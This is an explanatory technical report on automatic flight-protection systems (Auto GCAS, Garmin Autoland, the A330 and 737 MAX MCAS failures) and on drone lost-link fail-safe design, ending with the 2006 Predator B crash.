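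The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the unconscious student as the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, in a message quoted by Defence Blog. A less authoritative source, MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically*, gives 11 pilots. Its title calls the system AI, although Auto GCAS follows written rules. Neither count is recent, so the total may now be higher. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019, but Asia Times reported no saves on the F-35A about a year later.

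A count of saves leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't provide a failure rate. Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. Pilots would probably complain if it often interrupted their attacks, so this is indirect evidence that needless recoveries are rare, but a few interviews can't show how rare. The system can avoid only ground that is on its map, and only if it knows where the aircraft is, so gaps in the map and position errors are likely causes of failure.

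A supervisor of this kind could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network, but it might have to act far more often than it does for pilots. The test flights alone can't rule out a failure rate of 1.8 per 1,000 attempted recoveries. If a network dived at the ground once every 10,000 flight hours, that rate would mean 180 crashes per billion hours, far above the target of one.

### Emergency autoland

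Auto GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds, whereas Autoland, which the avionics company Garmin makes for light aircraft, flies it for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start Autoland with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start by itself. It then selects an airport, reports the emergency to air traffic control and lands the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. Selecting an airport is harder than choosing a pull-up because the nearest runway may be too short, in bad weather or behind a mountain.

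The first reported emergency landing by Garmin Autoland took place on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Garmin confirmed the activation and the successful landing in a statement quoted in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025). The FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system had been activated, according to *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025).

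Later accounts say that the cabin lost pressure and both pilots stayed conscious, although AVweb first reported that the pilot was incapacitated. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the system activated automatically after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and the pilots left it engaged because the flying conditions were complex. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* also reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it on. An update to AVweb's story instead says that the crew decided to activate the system.

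The landing shows that the system can complete the task outside a test, but it did not test the system without a capable pilot on board, the situation it exists for. One success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so most of the case for Autoland has to come from its certification tests. If FLYING's account is right, the system took control from two pilots who could still fly. This did little harm because the pilots could have disengaged it and the automatic flight was safe.

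### Qantas flight 72

A false activation did much more harm on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is so large that the wing loses lift. The A330's flight control computers protect against this by pushing the nose down if the angle becomes too large. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, describes how this protection injured 119 people on an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling.

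Three units supplied the angle of attack. For most other quantities, the computers used the median of three readings, which a single false reading can hardly affect. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2 because of aerodynamic differences between the sensors' positions. They compared all three readings to detect errors. If unit 1 or 2 gave a reading far from the others, the computers kept using the previous value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid.

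While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief false readings, probably because it was attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. The computers filtered out almost all of them. About two minutes later, one false reading started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when it ended. The correct angle was about 2.3 degrees and the false reading was 50.6, so the computers used

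(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

The middle reading would have been close to 2.3 degrees, but the computers moved the elevators (the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down) 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on pitch. The aircraft descended 690 feet. Twelve people were seriously injured, and injuries were generally worse among those not wearing seat belts.

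Less than three minutes later it happened again. Each computer calculates its commands in two separate channels, and computer 1 had stopped controlling the elevators because its channels disagreed. Computer 2 took over, but it applied the same rule to the same faulty data, so the spare computer gave no protection against this common-cause failure. This time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

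The rule dated from 1991 or 1992. Engineers introduced the flaw while correcting a problem that flight tests had revealed in an earlier version. In their safety assessment, they identified a false nose-down command as a danger, but not the pattern of readings that caused this one. Reviews, simulations and tests did not reveal it either. The ATSB knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340.

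The ATSB considers that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the rule handled every type of input, especially when it switched modes. Written rules allow such a check but do not ensure that anyone does it. They also made the repair easier, because Airbus could remove the 1.2-second wait and add a check that rejects a unit with erratic readings.

The ATSB classified the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, partly because the designers had limited the protections near the ground. One of the two mechanisms behind the command did not operate at low speeds, and false readings of this kind could not trigger the other below 500 feet. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet. The observed rate was acceptable for a hazardous failure under the certification guidance, but the ATSB still called the flaw very undesirable.

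### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The original Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX had no limit that kept the aircraft controllable after repeated false activations. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS could push the nose down at a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that carries the elevators.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. According to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service, a workshop had miscalibrated a replacement angle-of-attack sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. The false reading triggered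 MCAS, which moved the stabiliser nose-down.

Pilots could counter this with an electric trim switch, but when they released it, MCAS reset and moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each movement was the same size regardless of the stabiliser's position, so the movements added up until the pilots could not hold the nose up with the elevators alone. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

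Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong and did not fit the "Major" classification given to an MCAS failure. That classification is one step below hazardous, and Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a function below the hazardous class was allowed to depend on one sensor. Boeing's error about how pilots would react therefore led it to misjudge how much sensing MCAS needed.

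According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the investigators listed nine contributing factors, including dependence on one sensor. They counted any factor whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so they did not put all the blame on the software.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved in this way. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed shortly after take-off. The FAA grounded the model three days later. Flight data from both accidents showed that the crews could not manage the stabiliser's movement and the other effects of the failed sensor at the same time. The FAA wrote its review before the Ethiopian investigation finished, so its account of the second crash relies on preliminary and interim findings.

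The FAA's review lists the changes to MCAS:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | One | Two, compared with each other |
| Activations | Repeated after each use of the trim switch | One for each high-angle event |
| Total movement of the stabiliser | Could exceed what the elevators could counter | Stops while the pilot still has enough elevator control |
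| Alert when the sensors disagree | Only with an optional indicator | On every aircraft |

The review also found an extremely rare computer failure, separate from the sensor fault, that required the pilots to act quickly. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops false stabiliser commands from the flight control computers. The FAA's principle for both problems was that safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

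### Sensors, authority and the pilot's override

A system that takes control can prevent accidents and still do more harm than good, depending on what its false activations cost. Suppose it prevents *s* crashes per million flight hours and activates falsely *f* times, and that a fraction *c* of the false activations end in a crash. It saves more aircraft than it destroys only if

*s* > *f* × *c*

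An automatic system that prevents one crash for every ten false activations does net harm if more than one in ten of those activations is fatal. Some false activations are acceptable with Auto GCAS because an unnecessary recovery usually means a short climb. They were not acceptable with the original MCAS because one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

The number of sensors a function needs depends on whether the aircraft can fly without it. Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, because a pilot can fly the aircraft with MCAS inactive. A function that has to keep working after a sensor fails needs at least three independent readings and a sound way to combine them. The flight computers on Qantas 72 had three readings but combined them badly. A drone's avoidance layer is a harder case, because shutting it down when its sensors disagree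 could leave the drone unprotected just as another aircraft approaches.

MCAS only has to push the nose down slightly, so it makes sense to limit how far it can move the controls. Auto GCAS needs strong control inputs, since a gentle pull-up would not have saved the unconscious student. Its designers instead restricted when it acts and for how long. Autoland has no comparable limit on how long it can control the aircraft, which makes the decision to activate it more important.

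The pilot can override Auto GCAS, according to Defence Blog. This protects against a needless recovery, but the system can't wait for the pilot's approval, because the pilot may be unconscious. An override is also a poor safeguard if the crew has to diagnose the fault first. On Qantas 72, the crew had two minutes to prevent the first pitch-down, and could have done so only by switching off the faulty unit's air data. But they received no message instructing them to do this, and the ATSB found that nobody could reasonably have expected it of them. Airbus then issued a procedure, and when the same fault occurred on another A330 that December, the crew switched off the data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down.

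A remote pilot has less information than those crews, who could feel the aircraft move and hear its alarms. Without a command link, the pilot also cannot override the automatic system, and the aircraft's safety depends on its sensors and the limits its designers set.

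## What an aircraft can do when its command link drops

After the command link drops, the aircraft can follow only the instructions its designers and operator gave it before the flight. These instructions form a fail-safe sequence in which the aircraft detects the loss, waits in case the link recovers, chooses a behaviour, alerts other people if it can, carries out the behaviour, and responds if the link returns. In most current drones, timers and written rules run this sequence, so the control is deterministic.

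### Detecting the loss

An aircraft can detect a failed link only indirectly, when messages stop arriving. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, from the manual of a free autopilot program, describes the usual method. The ground station regularly sends a short message called a heartbeat, and the autopilot measures the time since the last one. The method works the same whether the drone has flown out of range, the operator has switched off the ground station or a wire has come loose.

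A heartbeat tests the link in only one direction. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* notes that the ground station can lose contact with an aircraft that is still receiving heartbeats. The pilot sees old data while the aircraft flies on normally. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a setting that also triggers the fail-safe when the radio reports that the ground is no longer receiving the aircraft's signal.

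A heartbeat can also get through a link that is too slow to steer by, so a simple heartbeat timer does not count such a link as interrupted, although ICAO does. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) lists long delays and missing data packets as separate problems from signal loss. Skydio (2024), a US manufacturer, leaves this problem to the pilot of its X10 drone, who should fly to an area with better signal if the video gets worse or the controls lag.

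Some radio receivers hide the loss of the link from the autopilot by sending it preset control signals. ArduPilot describes how this could cause a crash. In its example, a drone far from home has begun an emergency landing because its battery is nearly empty, and then goes out of radio range. The receiver sends a preset command, such as one to return home, which cancels the landing, and the drone crashes.

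### How long to wait

If a drone loses its link and keeps flying its route at 20 m/s for 60 seconds, it travels 1.2 km before reacting.

Manufacturers have chosen very different waits between losing the link and responding. The table gives defaults from ArduPilot, Skydio's *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, and Lamprecht's draft manual for a delivery drone, in *Uncrew C2 Loss*. PX4 is another free autopilot program, and its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes the wait and the action as settings for each vehicle.

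| System | Default wait | Distance at 20 m/s | Action after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot, multirotor | 5 s | 100 m | Chosen by the operator |
| ArduPilot, advanced fail-safe | 10 s | 200 m | Fly a route stored for this purpose |
| Skydio X10D | 10 s | 200 m | Return |
| Delivery drone described by Lamprecht | 45 s | 900 m | Return |
| DeltaQuad | 60 s | 1,200 m | Return (the Tactical version continues its mission) |
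| PX4 | Set for each vehicle | Varies | Usually hold for a set time, then act |

A short wait has the opposite problem, because harmless gaps in the signal trigger the fail-safe. Suppose the link drops out 20 times an hour for three seconds on average, and the share of gaps lasting longer than *t* seconds is exp(−*t*/3). A 5-second wait would then cause 3.8 needless responses an hour, a 10-second wait 0.7 an hour, and a 20-second wait about one every 39 hours. A 60-second wait would prevent almost all of these, but the drone would fly 800 metres further before reacting to a real loss than it would with a 20-second wait.

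Real gaps don't follow such a simple formula. For example, a hill can block the signal for a minute every time the drone passes behind it. *A Survey of Medical Drones from Flight Dynamics, Guidance, Navigation, and Control* (2026) describes planning methods that account for radio coverage, and teams of aircraft that relay the signal. An operator who has mapped the gaps could set a longer wait behind the hill and a short one elsewhere.

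ArduPilot developer Mackay (2014) worried in *Copter GCS failsafe* that a 5-second limit, which is now the default, would cause unexpected returns and landings, for example when someone had connected a ground station and then disconnected it.

Designers can avoid much of the trade-off by having the drone wait in one place. By default, most of PX4's fail-safes first make a multirotor hover or a fixed-wing aircraft circle for a set time. With a 5-second timeout and a 25-second hold, the link has 30 seconds to recover, but the drone covers only about 100 metres of its route. Skydio's X10 hovers during the wait if a pilot was flying it by hand, but continues if it was doing an automatic task.

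Manual flight needs a much shorter timeout, because the autopilot keeps obeying the last stick position until it declares the signal lost. If the link drops while the pilot is holding the stick forward and planning to stop before a building, the drone keeps flying towards it. Skydio's parameter for this timeout is half a second, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 10 metres.

How long a drone waits may also have to depend on what it was doing when the link dropped. The delivery drone in Lamprecht's manual lowers parcels on a cable. After 45 seconds without contact, its software checks whether the winch is locked. If it isn't, the drone waits another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then tries to retract the cable. If the winch is still unlocked after 105 seconds in total, the drone lets the cable out and flies home. A separate 5-second timeout applies if the autopilot loses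 contact with another computer on the drone, since that fault has nothing to do with radio reception.

### When the link comes back

The link may recover while the drone is flying home. An ArduPilot multirotor stays in its fail-safe mode until the pilot selects another, which matches ICAO's rule that only the pilot can end the lost link state. ArduPilot's fixed-wing software resumes the previous mode if radio control returns during the short first stage, when the aircraft normally circles, but not after the second stage begins.

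The advanced version normally resumes the mission automatically when the link returns. A drone at the edge of radio range can then repeatedly lose the link, turn back, regain the link and resume its outward flight until the battery runs low. A supervisor that returns control too early has the same problem. ArduPilot lets the operator limit how many times the aircraft may resume the mission, or keep it on the fail-safe route even after the link recovers.

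### Continuing, holding and returning

To continue its mission, a drone needs a stored route, a reliable position, enough energy and traffic avoidance that works without the pilot. Continuing makes sense when the drone is nearly at its destination or when turning back would take it over more people. It is also usually right during a landing, and ArduPilot has a setting for this. The danger is that conditions may change when nobody can update the aircraft. *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) gives the example of a cargo drone whose route crosses a motorway. If there is an accident on the motorway, rescue helicopters may arrive, and the drone has to stay clear of them.

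Holding is a good response to a short interruption. ArduPilot makes a fixed-wing aircraft circle partly because the changing direction of its antenna may restore the signal. But if something at that location is blocking the signal, waiting there won't help. DeltaQuad warns that if the operator has disabled the link-loss response and the link fails while the drone is paused, the drone will keep holding until the link returns or the low-battery fail-safe starts.

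Returning home is the most common default, and DeltaQuad notes that many local rules require it. According to PX4's *Return Mode*, the drone needs to know its position and have an unobstructed path. Many drones first climb to a set height and then fly straight home. The Skydio X10D's current default return height is at least 60 metres above the landing place. A drone flying straight home at that height without obstacle sensing would hit an 80-metre mast in its path. Retracing the outward route is longer but avoids obstacles off that route. The delivery drone in Lamprecht's manual uses its planned route when it loses its onboard computer. According to *RTL Mode*, ArduPilot plans a route around geofences only if the operator has turned that function on.

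"Home" can also be the wrong place to return to. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)* defines home as the place where the operator armed the aircraft, provided that it had a satellite position by then. If the operator launched from a boat that has since moved, the drone returns to open water. The Skydio X10 returns to a home point if the operator has set one. If not, it goes to the last place where it tracked a subject or, failing that, to where it took off.

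Wind may leave an aircraft with too little energy to return home. Suppose a drone that flies at 20 m/s through the air takes off with 18 minutes of battery and loses its link 10 km from home. In still air, the round trip takes 16.7 minutes. With an 8 m/s tailwind on the way out, the drone's ground speed is 28 m/s going out and 12 m/s coming back, so the round trip takes 19.8 minutes and the drone comes down about 1.3 km short. Continuing outward for 60 seconds before turning would add 200 seconds to the round trip, because the drone would need 140 seconds to fly back over the extra distance.

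PX4 has a fail-safe that starts a return when the estimated remaining flight time is only just enough to get back. This is safer than relying on a fixed battery percentage. PX4's *Parameter Reference* lists default thresholds of 7% for a critical battery, which commonly triggers a return, and 5% for an emergency, which commonly triggers a landing. The 2% between them gives about 22 seconds of flight on the 18-minute battery, or 260 metres against that headwind, so a drone that relied on these two thresholds alone would usually land wherever it was when the battery reached 5%.

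### Diverting, landing and terminating

A nearer landing place can solve the energy problem. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* lets a drone fly to home or a "rally point", whichever is closest. Somebody has to survey and upload the rally points before the flight, and PX4's *Safety Point Planning* states that drones do not use them by default. The closest point is not always the quickest to reach. In the same wind, a site 3 km upwind takes 250 seconds to reach and one 5 km downwind takes 179. A prepared site may also be occupied when the drone arrives, and nobody can warn the drone without a link.

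To land at once, a multirotor needs height control and clear ground below, but it doesn't need a map or enough battery to fly elsewhere. Landing at once is reasonable low over an empty field, but bad over a road, a lake or a crowd. A fixed-wing aircraft can't descend vertically, so it needs a long clear strip.

Flight termination sacrifices the aircraft. ArduPilot's version for fixed-wing aircraft shuts off the motor and moves the control surfaces to their limits, so that the aircraft spins into the ground. Once this starts, the aircraft can't recover. ArduPilot's developers added it for the Outback Challenge, a competition whose rules prioritized keeping the aircraft inside a defined area over saving it.

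Where the aircraft comes down depends on how the flight ends. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 90 metres while flying at 20 m/s falls for about 4.3 seconds, travels 86 metres forwards and hits the ground with a downward speed of 42 m/s. A parachute that slowed the descent to 5 m/s would keep the drone in the air for 18 seconds, and an 8 m/s wind would carry it 144 metres. Operators therefore need a larger clear area for a parachute, unless the slower impact is safe enough for the people below.

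Deliberately crashing a drone can be acceptable over the sea. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a plan for deliveries to an offshore wind farm in which the drone can respond to an abnormal condition only by returning home or, as a last resort, crashing deliberately into the water. They rule out deliberate crashes for humanitarian deliveries because the operator may not know of any safe place to crash and may need the drone for the next load.

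### Choosing by phase, ground, energy and position

No single response to a lost link is safe throughout a flight. The table applies the points above to a multirotor delivery drone whose motors and traffic avoidance still work and whose time to wait for the link to return has run out.

| Phase and ground below | Enough energy to return | Enough only for a nearer prepared site | Satellite position lost |
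|---|---|---|---|
| Just after take-off, above the clear launch site | Return and land | Land at once | Land at once |
| Cruising over farmland | Return by a route known to be clear | Divert | Return using another source of position, or land if there is none |
| Cruising over a town | Return or continue, whichever exposes fewer people | Divert | Leave the town using another source of position; parachute as a last resort |
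| Cruising over the sea | Return | Divert to the shore or a platform | Head for the shore, away from ships; ditch if the battery runs out |
| Lowering a parcel | Retract the cable, then return | Retract the cable, then divert | Release the cable and land |
| Landing on a clear pad | Continue | Continue | Continue, with a camera to limit drift if there is one |

If the drone doesn't have enough battery to reach a prepared site, it should land while it can still control its descent. Over a town, it could come down on a street, so the operator has to choose a route with prepared sites close enough together for the drone to reach one.

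If several fail-safes trigger at once, the PX4 autopilot takes the most severe action, and it ranks landing as more severe than returning. Suppose a drone is set to return if it loses manual control and to land if it loses its link to the ground station. If it loses both, it lands, whether it is above a field or a motorway, because the ranking is fixed. This rule is easy to check and always selects a single action, but the more severe action isn't always safer.

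### Losing the link and the position together

Losing the command link and the satellite position at the same moment is likely enough to plan for, because the two failures are not independent. Electrical interference, a fault in a shared power supply, or a jammer that covers both frequencies can affect both receivers. This is the same common-cause problem that undermines a supervisor, and here it removes both the pilot's help and a known position, on which most link-loss responses depend.

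A drone that doesn't know its position can't return home. An ArduPilot multirotor set to return home when its link drops lands instead if its satellite position is unusable. The delivery drone in Lamprecht (*Dual Loss of Navigation Systems and Link*) also lands immediately, drifting with the wind as it descends. If it hits something and tips too far, a parachute opens. The manual classes the outcome as minor but lists injuries and damage to crewed aircraft among the possible results.

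A drone that descends from 90 metres at 1.5 m/s takes a minute to land. If it drifts with an 8 m/s wind, it lands 480 metres away. A faster descent reduces the drift but makes the landing harder. A drone told to "land at once" could therefore come down anywhere within several hundred metres, so the ground directly below it may be irrelevant.

Fixed-wing aircraft can keep flying for a while without a position fix. PX4 makes them circle at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the fix returns, then land or terminate the flight. After 20 seconds without a satellite position, ArduPilot switches to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and time. If the wind estimate is wrong by 2 m/s, the position error grows by 120 metres a minute. A 10 km flight at 20 m/s takes 500 seconds, so the error reaches 1 km, which is small enough for getting away from a town but too large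 for finding a landing pad.

An aircraft can navigate better by comparing its current camera images with those from earlier in the flight. Skydio says its X10 can return to a known safe location this way without satellite signals. The method needs light and recognisable features, so it is less suitable over water or in fog.

The order of the failures can also matter. In the forum discussion *Multiple Failsafe Events / Hierarchy*, a user of ArduPilot's advanced fail-safe reported that an aircraft that lost GPS and then radio control tried to return home without a working position. The first fail-safe had changed the route but not the flight mode, so the second one replaced it. This is one user's account, but engineers can check for such conflicts by simulating every pair of failures in both orders. ArduPilot can also be set to terminate the flight if link and position are lost together, which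 is acceptable over an empty test range but usually not over a town.

### Air traffic controllers and other aircraft

When a crewed aircraft's radio fails, its pilots can still see and avoid other traffic. When a drone loses its command link, there may be nobody who can do this, and its pilot may also lose contact with air traffic control if that contact relied on the same link. The controller can only move other aircraft out of the drone's way, so the controller needs to know where the drone will go.

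Suppose a drone loses its link while flying at 20 m/s, and the controller does not know what its fail-safe will do. Five minutes later, it could be anywhere within 6 km, an area of 113 square kilometres. If the drone always returns along a route the operator filed in advance, and the controller knows the timing to within a minute, it will be within 1.2 km of its expected position on that route. The remote pilot can telephone the controller to confirm the procedure, and a larger aircraft can use its transponder to signal that the link has failed.

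In a 2012 project sponsored by the research organisation MITRE, students at George Mason University reported that manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable for controllers (*UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*). The students developed a quick way to compare proposed procedures from a controller's point of view. The table of defaults above shows that procedures still differ, at least among smaller drones.

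Predictable behaviour does not prevent a collision with an aircraft that the controller can't see, such as the light aircraft in the encounter over farmland. Onboard traffic avoidance must therefore keep running during every stage of the fail-safe. It must be able to interrupt a return home, steer around the other aircraft and then resume the return.

Simple traffic functions fall short of this. PX4's traffic fail-safe reacts to aircraft that broadcast their position, and its options are to do nothing, warn the pilot, return or land. A warning is useless without a link, and a return could take the drone towards the other aircraft.

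Returning drones can also endanger each other. Lamprecht's manual lists server failure as a possible cause of a lost link, and one such failure could affect an operator's whole fleet. If every drone then flew home, they would arrive at the same few landing pads within minutes, and no pilot could control the order in which they landed. Different return heights, several landing sites and staggered arrival times would reduce the risk while keeping each flight predictable.

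### A termination device outside the autopilot

All of these responses depend on a working autopilot. According to ArduPilot, its standard fail-safe can't detect failures of the autopilot's hardware, errors in its software or motor failures. A frozen autopilot can't cut the motors, even if it is programmed to. A last-resort device should therefore have its own processor and power, and its own way to stop the motors or release the parachute.

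ArduPilot's advanced version provides part of this separation. A second processor on the autopilot board terminates the flight if it loses contact with the main one. The main processor can also send a pulse ten times a second to a separate board, which can act when the pulses stop. PX4 accepts a trigger from an external device. According to PX4's documentation, the ASTM standard for drone parachutes, F3322, requires an external trigger.

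A termination device triggered only by radio command won't work if its radio has also failed. One triggered by the loss of a signal doesn't need a working radio, but a loose wire could interrupt the signal and bring down a healthy aircraft. As with automatic pull-ups, the crashes the device prevents have to outweigh those it causes. PX4 leaves termination off by default, and ArduPilot requires the operator to enter a specific number to activate it.

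The device must also act early enough for the drone to come down inside the limit. If it takes half a second to react, a drone at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before it loses power and another 86 metres while falling from 90 metres. If the device acts only when the drone crosses a boundary, the operator must set that boundary about 100 metres inside the real limit, plus an allowance for wind. A device that uses the autopilot's satellite receiver to measure the boundary is not fully independent of the autopilot.

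### Preplanned routes or a choice on board

Engineers disagree about how much an aircraft should decide for itself after losing its link. In the simplest design, the operator chooses the response before take-off and the aircraft carries it out. ArduPilot's advanced version of this lets the operator plan a whole route, in which the aircraft might circle for a minute, fly home along a certain path, change height and land. Inspectors can read the plan, test it in a simulator and give it to air traffic control.

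Fixed plans can go out of date. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that simple, rigid rules may save the aircraft but lose the mission, and that an onboard planner could protect both by weighing the remaining fuel, the available landing sites and the importance of the cargo. They expect one remote pilot to supervise many cargo drones, so even with a working link the pilot may not have an accurate picture of each flight in time to help. But they say present automation may be enough for most cargo drone operations. Their case is strongest for large aircraft on long, changeable routes.

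An aircraft can choose a route on board without a learned controller. A hand-written algorithm can calculate the time and energy needed to reach each site and discard routes that cross closed airspace. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) cites work from as early as 2006 on emergency flight planning after a total loss of thrust. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, earlier researchers showed that an aircraft's own computer can plan a path using several criteria, but those researchers planned only for a single destination and did not consider which landing sites were available.

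Such a planner can still be hard to predict, since a small change in the wind could make it choose a different site. One compromise is to let the aircraft choose only from a short list of routes and sites that people have approved and shared with controllers. It can then avoid a storm, and a controller has only three or four possible paths to keep clear. But the aircraft can't land in an unlisted field, which might be the best choice if a motor is also failing.

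Learned vision becomes useful when the aircraft has to choose a landing site on ground that nobody has surveyed. A neural network could label parts of a camera image as grass, water, roof or road, and a written rule could then select a large enough patch of grass. The network would be flight-critical, because an error might land the drone on someone. A laser rangefinder can check that the ground is flat, but it may not distinguish a lawn from a playground.

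Such a network's approvals are less reliable in a city, where a bad landing would do the most harm, than in the countryside, because fewer of the candidate sites are safe. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of safe sites as safe and wrongly labels 5% of unsafe sites as safe. In the countryside, 18 of 20 candidate sites might be safe. The network would approve about 17 of these and, on average, 0.1 of the two unsafe ones, so fewer than one in 100 approved sites would be unsafe. In a city, perhaps only one of the 20 is safe. With the same error rates, the network would approve an average of 0.95 safe sites and 0.95 unsafe ones, so half of the sites it approved would be unsafe.

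Judging by these figures, which are invented, a safer first use would be to have the network inspect sites that people have already approved and reject any that are occupied. If an approved site is occupied one time in 50, and the network detects this 95% of the time, the drone would attempt to land on an occupied site once in 1,000 arrivals. The outcome when the network misses someone is the same as under a fixed plan. If it rejects a clear site by mistake, the drone needs enough energy to reach another, so a written rule has to require that reserve and limit how many sites the network may reject.

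### Jamming and false position signals

Jamming means drowning out a radio signal with a stronger one. A designer who treats it as a rare accident may choose a fail-safe that an opponent, or a careless person with a transmitter, can trigger at any time. Where jamming is likely, designers have to treat a lost link as a normal part of flight, and the aircraft needs a plan that is safe from take-off to landing without a pilot.

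Holding is a poor choice inside a jammed area, because the drone uses up its battery where the link is least likely to recover. Retracing the outward route is often better, since the link worked there a few minutes earlier. But the jammer may also block satellite navigation, so the drone can't rely on any return route unless it has another way to find its position.

False position signals are more dangerous than missing ones because the position may appear good. Suppose a false signal makes a drone's measured position 2 km east of its true one. When the drone returns home, it stops where its measured position matches the home position, which puts it 2 km west of home. It may land on a road or in a lake. A fail-safe that checks only for missing or inaccurate position data might not trigger, and a geofence that uses the same data would be wrong by the same 2 km. A false position at take-off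 could also make the drone store the wrong home position.

An aircraft can guard against errors in its satellite position by comparing it with measurements that don't depend on it, such as airspeed and heading, inertial sensors, or camera images of the ground. If the two disagree by more than their normal errors allow, the aircraft should stop using the satellite position and follow its plan for a lost position. This check detects large errors more reliably than small ones. The comparison can follow a written rule even if a learned system interprets the images.

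Military users have reasons to reject an automatic return. If jamming the link sends every drone home, an opponent can stop a mission without shooting anything down. A returning drone can also lead the opponent to the people who launched it. Crews may also switch off their transmitters to avoid detection, so a lost link doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong. DeltaQuad's Evo Tactical continues its mission by default after losing contact, because the company expects the link to drop when the crew uses the drone's "stealth switch".

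The same default would be hard to justify for a delivery over a town, where the value of the parcel is small compared with the risk to people. Even in military use, it suits a reconnaissance flight better than an armed one, because without a link nobody could call off an attack if civilians entered the area.

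## Accidents and incidents after a lost link

Most lost-link fail-safes are designed for an aircraft on which only the radio has failed. They rely on the engine still running, the stored route being correct, and the software following that route. In most of the cases below, at least one of these three conditions was not met, and in two of them the crew had cut the link themselves.

### Two crews that cut the link on purpose

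On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its pilot sat in a ground station in Arizona with two nearly identical consoles, one for flying and one for the camera. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes how the crash began when the flying console's screen froze and the pilot transferred control to the camera console. One lever there was in its middle position, which locks the iris when the console is controlling the camera but shuts off the engine's fuel when it is flying the aircraft. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before the transfer, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. Four seconds after the transfer, the display warned that the engine had stopped.

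The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The alarm sounded the same for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant the satellite link had failed. They switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure. The pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored course until somebody restored contact.

With its engine stopped, the aircraft could not climb. It could not restart the engine either, because the last lever position it had received was fuel off, and its automatic ignition worked only with the satellite system running. The aircraft had shut that system down to save battery power, which also removed the pilot's backup link. An instructor who arrived soon afterwards saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but the crew had already cut the link they needed to correct the mistake. The aircraft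 glided for about 17 minutes, sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and hit a hillside.

The procedure would have had other faults even with the engine running. The aircraft could not land by itself, so if nobody restored the link it would fly its route until the fuel ran out. A contractor had chosen the waypoints from a satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, and neither the contractor nor CBP checked in any other way that the points were clear of populated areas. Another pilot had set the procedure's first altitude to 9,000 feet, so an aircraft with a working engine would apparently have descended from 15,000 feet, where the air traffic controller expected it to be. The crew never told the controller which procedure they had loaded.

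A synopsis from the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) places the wreckage within 100 yards of a house and lists 22 recommendations. The NTSB wanted the aircraft to keep electrical power for its controls after an engine failure, and to have a way to restart the engine during the lost-link procedure without line-of-sight control. It also wanted routes that kept the risk to people low and led to a safe place to crash if the link never came back.

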